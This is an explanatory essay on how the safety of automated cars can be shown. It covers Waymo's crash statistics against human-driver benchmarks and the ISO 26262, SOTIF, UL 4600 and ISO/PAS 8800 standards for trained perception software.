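Suppose, to take invented figures, that design reviews and track tests justify as much confidence as a record of one death in 200 million miles, or 0.5 per 100 million. Another 1.3 million miles without a death lowers the estimate only to 0.497. Nearly all the confidence comes from the starting figure, and a critic who rejects that figure has no reason to accept the result. Strigini and Bev Littlewood had found in 1993 that test flights of airliners before certification likewise added almost nothing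 to the confidence people already had.

The last option is to release the cars gradually and measure their safety in use. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the thread Strigini was contributing to, Derek Jones called RAND's figure of 400 years for 8.8 billion miles "just silly". He objected that it assumed a fleet of a hundred cars, when Tesla sells more than a million a year. A million cars each driven 10,000 miles a year would cover the distance in under a year, but those cars would already have been sold, and RAND had asked what a company could prove before release. Kalra and Paddock themselves recommended pilot projects, with rules designed to change as evidence came in.

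Gradual release exposes the public to an unmeasured risk. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a driverless car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both companies' programmes ended. A small fleet limits how many people an unsafe system can hurt, but it also takes longer to gather enough data to show that the system is unsafe.

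### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo took the gradual route and opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of 2024, its cars had driven about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The total reached 220.6 million by March 2026, according to an earlier edition of Waymo's page, and 271.3 million by June. The cars drove about as far in those three months as they had in all the years through 2024. At that pace, they would have passed RAND's 275 million miles in early July.

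To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo takes data on its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, and data on human crashes from police records in the areas it serves. Both sets exclude motorways. The company raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes per mile. It counts every crash in which one of its cars hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault, but leaves out cars parked in a proper space.

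The result also depends on whether the benchmark counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A company's own crash rate is comparable to the crashed-vehicle rate, because a crash between one of its cars and someone else's adds one crash to its record, but only its own car's miles are counted. Comparing the company's rate with the national rate of crashes makes the company look almost twice as bad as it is. RAND's benchmark of 190 crashes per 100 million miles counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles.

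The figures to June 2026 are below. The first three rows follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Crashes causing | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag to open in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
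| Injury to a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |

Chance cannot explain these differences. The reduction in serious injuries is based on only three crashes, but its 95% confidence interval is still about 85% to 99% if the human rate is correct. The reduction is also larger for serious crashes, which suggests that counting minor crashes has not hidden a rise in severe ones in this fleet.

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes at junctions, 96% fewer than the expected 404, but in 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the expected 169. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the automated car is usually the one in front, as it was with Google's test cars.

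### An independent check

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tested the claim for the IIHS in *Rise of the machines*. They relied on Waymo for the mileage but judged the crashes themselves. They read descriptions of 736 incidents involving automated cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024, and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Those included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

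The reduction was 68% for all crashes (confidence interval 60% to 75%) and 81% for crashes with injuries. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, though this figure is based on two crashes. They were hit from behind 40% less often, which could still be due to chance. Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the method avoids estimating how many human crashes go unreported. Two very different methods agree on a large reduction, which is stronger evidence than either result alone.

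They agree much less on its size in a given city. For San Francisco, Waymo's page uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues used 1.27. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in this difference. Much of the rest is probably because Waymo weights the rate by district, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's approach is sounder in principle, because its taxis work mainly where traffic is dense, but the published 90% reduction in San Francisco therefore depends heavily on a model of where crashes happen. Using the lower rate, Teoh and colleagues still found 76% fewer injury crashes there, based on about five crashes.

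### Empty cars and better drivers

About half of the driverless Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured this effect for automated cars from all companies, using a language model to sort the crash descriptions. Someone was injured in 28% of the more severe crashes of driverless cars, compared with 66% for human drivers. When Jang counted only cars with people in them, the 28% rose to 44%. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap.

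This weakens the injury figures but does not overturn them. Jang compared the outcomes of crashes and did not measure how often they occur. Airbags also open whether or not a car is occupied, and Waymo's airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as its injury crashes. However, an empty taxi driving to its next customer adds traffic that a private car would not.

The human average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones, and people in old cars. Comparing Waymo's cars with this average shows what happens when they replace typical driving, but not whether they drive better than a sober, attentive person. That would require knowing how many miles such people drive, which nobody records. Insurance claims do allow a comparison with people in newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study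 of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people in recent models with modern driver assistance, so newer equipment explains little of the difference.

Waymo combines the miles driven on every software version it has used, so years of good results could mask a dangerous update. The fleet now drives enough miles for the company to test the rate of crashes with serious injury or death each quarter. Human drivers would have had about eleven such crashes over the miles Waymo drove between April and June 2026, so five or fewer would be a statistically significant improvement.

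A particular fault can also persist while the average looks good. The NTSB is investigating a crash in which a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The results cover surface streets in five areas with little snow. They do not carry over to motorways, colder cities or companies that publish no mileage.

### Deaths

Waymo's data now show that, on the streets it serves, its cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. It is not yet settled whether they are also in fewer fatal crashes, the outcome RAND considered first. Waymo says it still has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

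In Teoh and colleagues' study, human drivers were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, counting each vehicle involved. Over Waymo's 50 million miles, that rate predicts 1.1 fatal crashes. Waymo had none, but a fleet with the same crash rate as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of that result. Over 271.3 million miles, the human rate predicts six fatal crashes, and the difference would be statistically significant only if Waymo's cars had been in no more than one. They had already been in at least two by about 170 million miles.

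How much longer it will take to prove the cars safe depends on how safe they really are. If their true rate of fatal crashes is 80% below the human rate, about 285 million miles would give a good chance of showing it. If it is only 50% below, they would need nearly 900 million miles, or another three years at the pace of spring 2026.

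## Why the car safety standard did not fit trained software, and what engineers changed

Since mileage could not prove a car safe before release, the evidence had to come largely from how engineers designed and checked it. ISO 26262 had set out that work for car electronics since 2011. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, the standard rests on the principle that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level, so engineers do not have to measure how often the software makes mistakes. This suits a program written from a list of requirements, but a trained classifier has no complete list and always makes some mistakes.

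### Rating a hazard: full braking on a motorway

Work under ISO 26262 begins with a hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways a function could go wrong, consider each one in many driving situations, and rate the danger on three scales. Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) did this for NHTSA in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, using 201 driving situations. They identified nine hazards, including unrequested braking, which they gave the highest possible rating. The table shows how full braking on a busy motorway receives that rating.

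| Scale | Range | Full braking on a motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive) | S3: the vehicle behind may hit the car at high speed |
| Exposure | E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability) | E4: people often drive on busy motorways |
| Controllability | C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) | C3: neither driver has time to prevent the crash |

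The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D. The standard gives the levels in a table, but the table amounts to a sum:

total = S + E + C.

A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total needs only the company's ordinary quality management. Unwanted full braking scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. If engineers limited the braking so that people would probably survive the crash, severity would fall to S2 and the level to C. If the driver could also usually cancel the braking in time, the level would fall to B.

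The ratings are judgements, and a one-point difference usually changes the level. Two of Becker and colleagues' analysts disagreed about how well a driver could control unwanted acceleration on a motorway, and they never resolved the disagreement.

### From the rating to code and tests

Each hazard leads to a safety goal. Here the goal, rated level D, is to prevent unintended deceleration under all operating conditions. To make it testable, a manufacturer has to say how much deceleration counts as a violation. Becker and colleagues mention 0.2 g as an example, and hard braking reaches four or five times that.

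Engineers then divide the goal into requirements for each part of the system, and every requirement inherits the goal's level. Becker and colleagues wrote 198 requirements across all the hazards, covering areas such as sensors, power supply and communications. For example, if the brake controller detects a serious fault, it has to reach a safe state, typically within 150 to 250 milliseconds. A car at 130 km/h travels up to nine metres in that time. The safe state might switch off automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control but keep the anti-lock brakes.

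The level also determines whether ISO 26262 highly recommends a software technique, recommends it or makes no recommendation. At level D, for example, it highly recommends independent parallel redundancy, in which separate units do the same job, but at levels A and B it makes no recommendation about this. Programmers record which code fulfils each requirement and which tests check it, so that an assessor can trace a test result back to the hazard.

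Testers then create faults on purpose. In one test that Becker and colleagues propose, the car travels at 100 to 130 km/h while a false signal on its internal network imitates a braking request. The car passes if it detects the fault, brakes no more than it should and alerts the driver.

This works well for a short circuit or a corrupted message. But Becker and colleagues' safety goal covers only braking that neither the driver nor another system requested. If a camera system mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian and requests full braking, the brakes are correctly carrying out a real request, so the goal does not cover it. The analysis leaves wrong requests to the developer of the system that makes them. That developer then has to write requirements for the classifier, which Spanfelner and colleagues had found difficult.

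### A lorry seen from the side

One example of the difficulties is a lorry crossing in front of a car whose classifier was trained on pictures that show vehicles only from behind. NHTSA described this gap in training data after the Florida crash.

A programmer would start from a definition of a vehicle, and a reviewer could notice that it left out side views. The classifier learns from pictures instead. Engineers can write partial definitions, but Salay and Czarnecki showed their limits in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. Something upright with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this rule leaves out a person in a wheelchair. To apply it, a program would also have to recognise a leg, which is no easier to define than a pedestrian.

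If a view is missing from the training pictures, testing on pictures from the same collection will not reveal the gap. Even a representative collection may contain few dangerous situations, because they are rare in traffic.

ISO 26262 also calls for measuring code coverage, which is how much of a program the tests have run. At workshops described by Borg and colleagues, industry specialists asked what sufficient coverage would mean for a neural network. In ordinary code, a branch that no test has run may hide a mistake. A typical image network runs the same multiplications and additions on every picture, with different numbers. Testing the network on one photograph of an empty road can therefore run nearly all the code without showing whether the network would recognise a lorry.

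Engineers who add side views of lorries to the training pictures and retrain a network cannot assume that their earlier checks still hold. Salay and colleagues pointed out that training can produce a different network even from the same pictures, and that two networks may behave alike but differ greatly inside. With hand-written code, engineers can usually identify which parts a change affects.

If the classifier misses the lorry, nothing has malfunctioned, so the miss falls outside ISO 26262's definition of a hazard. The definition also excludes some effects on drivers. The standard requires engineers to deal with foreseeable misuse, but Salay and colleagues thought this too narrow. A driver may gradually lose the skill needed to take over even when the assistance system works correctly and is used as intended.

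Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, listed the absence of an attentive driver among the main obstacles to using the standard's development process for automated cars. Suppose engineers did rate the missed lorry as a hazard, with severity S3 and exposure E2. If an attentive driver can easily brake, controllability is C1 and the total is 6, too low for any integrity level. With nobody in the car to take over, controllability may be C3, though the lorry driver might still prevent the crash. A C3 rating raises the total to 8 and the level to B, which requires much stricter development for the same classifier making the same mistake.

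### How many of the techniques still applied

Salay and colleagues reviewed the 75 software techniques in ISO 26262. Of these, 34 concern individual software units, the level at which they thought carmakers should use trained components. About 40% of the 34 did not apply to a trained component at all. The rest applied directly or could be adapted.

Testing with inputs at the limits of their permitted range applies unchanged to a network, because the tester does not need to know how the component works inside. Fault injection also applies, since an engineer can break connections or change weights at random and observe the effect. A walk-through, in which reviewers read the code together, would need adapting. A ban on using one variable name for two purposes does not apply to a network.

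These figures count techniques, not how much safety each one provides. Most of the highly recommended techniques that applied directly were for the lower integrity levels, where less is at stake. In their 2018 study, Salay and Czarnecki weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it:

share still usable = total weight of usable methods ÷ total weight of all methods.

A highly recommended method counts as 2 and a recommended one as 1. The study calculated the share separately for two obstacles.

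| Obstacle | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the program | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the program | 26% | 97% |

A neural network that recognises pedestrians is hard to inspect, and engineers have no specification to compare it with. Either obstacle can rule out a method, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain usable. Better inspection tools would raise the limit for verification to 50%, but engineers would still lack a specification.

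In the summer of 2017, Borg and colleagues surveyed 49 people who worked on safety-critical systems, 20 of them in the car industry. Only ten thought their organisation was well prepared to check trained software. The respondents were volunteers, so the survey is better evidence that concern was widespread than of the precise proportion who shared it.

### The case for stretching the standard

Several engineers thought existing methods could still work if the rest of the car compensated for the classifier's errors. ISO 26262 already requires engineers to plan for parts failing. Salay and colleagues noted that a trained component fails in a familiar way, by giving a wrong output for some input, so engineers can still use the usual analysis of a failure's effects.

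Salay and colleagues recommended using training only for functions that nobody can specify, and only inside individual components. Engineers can specify "detect any obstacle within ten metres", for example, and build it from radar or laser measurements with ordinary code. A car that stops for every obstacle also stops for pedestrians, without having to recognise them. The researchers also advised against end-to-end networks, because the standard relies on a stable division into parts that engineers can check one by one.

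For the trained parts that remained, they suggested redundant recognisers, trained on different data, with a warning when their outputs disagree. This helps only if the recognisers make different mistakes. Suppose each of two recognisers misses 1% of vehicles. If the misses are unrelated, both will miss one vehicle in 10,000. But if a tenth of the misses involve views that neither training set contains, both will miss at least one in 1,000. The lorry could easily be one of these, because two teams that collect pictures from the driver's seat will both get mostly rear views of vehicles.

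Koopman and Wagner proposed separating the complex software from a simpler safety function that monitors it. Existing methods can then establish that the monitor works, even if nobody can do the same for the complex software. Borg and colleagues describe a version in which the monitor is a "safety cage" developed to a high integrity level, and the function inside it needs only ordinary quality management.

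Such a monitor could be a hand-written limiter that ends emergency braking after one second unless radar has confirmed the obstacle. At 8 m/s², an unconfirmed false detection would then slow the car by at most 29 km/h. The limiter does not have to determine whether a pedestrian is there. But it cannot help with the lorry, where the danger is that the car does not brake. That requires another way of detecting the lorry, and in Florida the radar missed it too.

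Another type of monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data, as Pomerleau's reliability estimate for ALVINN did. Borg and colleagues envisaged one that would pass control to conventional software when an image was too unfamiliar. The classifier's own score is a poor substitute because it may be high even for an unfamiliar image.

If such a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of frames at ten frames a second, it would raise 360 false alarms an hour. Slowing slightly each time might be acceptable, but braking hard would not be.

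Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, went further by fitting the whole development of a trained component into the standard's existing documents. They argued that companies already knew these procedures, that the trained part has to work with conventional parts, and that a separate standard could contradict the old one. They cited a figure that engineers could use or adapt 70% of the highly recommended unit techniques, but acknowledged that nobody had shown how well those techniques catch the new kinds of failure.

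Borg and colleagues took the opposite view, that closing the gap would probably require new standards, and on this narrower question they were right. The second edition of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles* (2018), added provisions for motorcycles, lorries and buses, but Radlak and colleagues found that it still did not cover machine learning. The engineers who wanted to extend the standard were right that it remained necessary, because a network runs on a chip that can overheat or lose power like any other. The later standards add to ISO 26262 rather than replace it.

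### SOTIF: hazards without a fault

In 2019, ISO published ISO/PAS 21448, a provisional standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) that covered driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2. The full standard, ISO 21448, followed in 2022 and covers Levels 1 to 5.

Under SOTIF, engineers look for a weakness in the design and a condition that turns it into dangerous behaviour. In the example, the weakness is a classifier trained only on rear views of vehicles, and the triggering condition is a lorry crossing the road. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

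| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | A lorry ahead, seen from behind, which the car recognises | An odd trailer that nobody has tested, but which the car recognises |
| Hazardous | The crossing lorry, once somebody has noticed the gap | The crossing lorry, before anybody has noticed |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous groups. Once they know about the lorry, they can add side views to the training set, add a sensor, or limit the system to roads without crossing traffic. They then test the change with a crossing target. SOTIF also covers foreseeable misuse, so developers have to consider a driver who isn't watching the road.

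Finding the unknown hazards is harder. Engineers can vary conditions in simulation, drive on unfamiliar roads and work through lists of past problems. Radlak and colleagues cite a catalogue of 1,470 hazards that could affect computer vision. A method from statistics, the Good–Turing estimate, can indicate how much remains to be found:

share of future errors that will be of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all errors seen.

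Suppose a test fleet records 400 recognition errors, 60 of which are the only one of their kind. About 15% of the next errors will be of a kind not yet recorded. If that share falls to 1% with more driving, engineers have better reason to think they know the main problems. The estimate covers only errors that somebody noticed, on roads like those the fleet used. It also doesn't show how dangerous the remaining kinds are, and rare fatal errors pose the same difficulty here as they do when engineers try to prove safety by mileage.

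While ISO was still drafting the provisional SOTIF standard, Salay and Czarnecki also pointed out that it dealt with the vehicle and its hazards but had no counterpart to ISO 26262's detailed requirements for software development. A team could learn from it that crossing lorries were dangerous, but not how to build a better training set.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600, first drafted by Koopman and colleagues and published in April 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, applies to fully automated products. It requires developers to argue in a safety case that the product is safe enough, and it lists the topics that the argument has to address. It does not prescribe any technology or way of developing the car. ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, but mainly to document that the developers followed the prescribed steps with enough rigour.

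For the crossing lorry, the developer might claim that the car detects any vehicle in its path early enough to stop. The developer could divide this claim by viewing angle, distance and light, and support each part with test results. An assessor can then object that a good average over 100,000 pictures is no evidence about side views if none of the pictures show one. Under a standard that only requires checks on procedures, the assessor could miss this omission.

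The evidence also has to show why the car passed a test. In *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2018) proposed building in "observability points", where engineers can see what the software has concluded partway through. A car may stop for a lorry on a test track because it has recognised the lorry, or because it has mistaken the lorry's shadow for something else. Only the first reason is evidence that it will stop for the next lorry. They also wanted monitoring to continue throughout the car's life. For instance, a developer could count how often the laser sensor tracks a large object that the classifier fails to recognise until the car is too close to stop.

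UL 4600 sets no minimum level of performance for a car, so two companies can both satisfy it while accepting different risks. A safety case can also become a defense of a conclusion its writers have already reached. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. Those responsible had assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record was safe. Independent reviewers reduce this risk if they look for ways the safety claim could be false.

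### ISO/PAS 8800 and the training data

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and fills much of the gap that Salay and Czarnecki found in SOTIF. It supplements ISO 26262 and SOTIF with a development process for trained components, including requirements, analysis and checks for the data. Developers also have to plan how they will monitor the component after release.

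Engineers can now find the missing view of the lorry before training begins. If the safety requirement is to recognise vehicles from every side, the data requirements should list the viewing angles, and counting the pictures for each angle will show which have none. Twelve angles, 8 types of vehicle, 5 distances and 4 kinds of light make 1,920 combinations. Including 5 kinds of weather raises the number to 9,600, and 100 pictures of each would require 960,000 pictures. The list still leaves out partly hidden vehicles and unusual loads. Engineers have to decide which features matter, and if they never think of viewing angle, they will not find the gap this way.

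Salay and Czarnecki had suggested a useful kind of partial requirement that needs no definition of a vehicle. It states which changes to an input should leave the answer the same:

F(g(I)) = F(I),

where I is the input, F is the classifier and g is the change. A lorry remains a lorry when it turns. Engineers can therefore turn a computer model of one through a full circle in steps of five degrees and check that the classifier reports a vehicle in all 72 pictures. A classifier trained on rear views would probably fail at the side. The test can show that a fault exists, but passing it does not prove that the classifier will recognise every real lorry, since the computer model may lack details that matter.

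### Adoption and the return of end-to-end driving

Regulators have taken up the safety case more readily than any particular technical method. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would examine how companies ensure their automated cars are safe. California's 2025 proposal for driverless permits and the draft UN regulation of January 2026 both called for a safety case. A safety case suits regulators who, like Nevada's in 2011, lack the expertise to write their own technical tests, though someone still has to judge whether its argument is sound.

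Aurora, an American developer of driverless lorries, put a safety case to early commercial use. In spring 2025 it declared the case complete and began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the lorry's manufacturer, PACCAR, asked it to, citing prototype parts in the vehicle. Aurora said the observer was not needed for safety. The two companies had reached different conclusions about the same lorry, and neither conclusion needed a regulator's approval.

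The new standards are harder to apply to large end-to-end networks. Salay and colleagues had advised against such networks in 2017, yet Tesla replaced most of its hand-written code for city driving with one in 2024. A single network gives engineers fewer natural places to check whether the car has recognised the lorry. Developers can train the network to output what it detects, but they must then show that this output reflects what determined the steering and braking.

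NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 also outputs text explaining its path. In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki had already distinguished explanations, which describe how a network reached its answer, from justifications, which it has learned to produce because people find them convincing. They considered only explanations suitable as evidence of safety. If the car stops as a lorry crosses and the text mentions the lorry, an assessor still needs to test whether the lorry caused the car to stop. One way is to remove the lorry from the recorded images, leave everything else the same, and see whether both the path and the text change.
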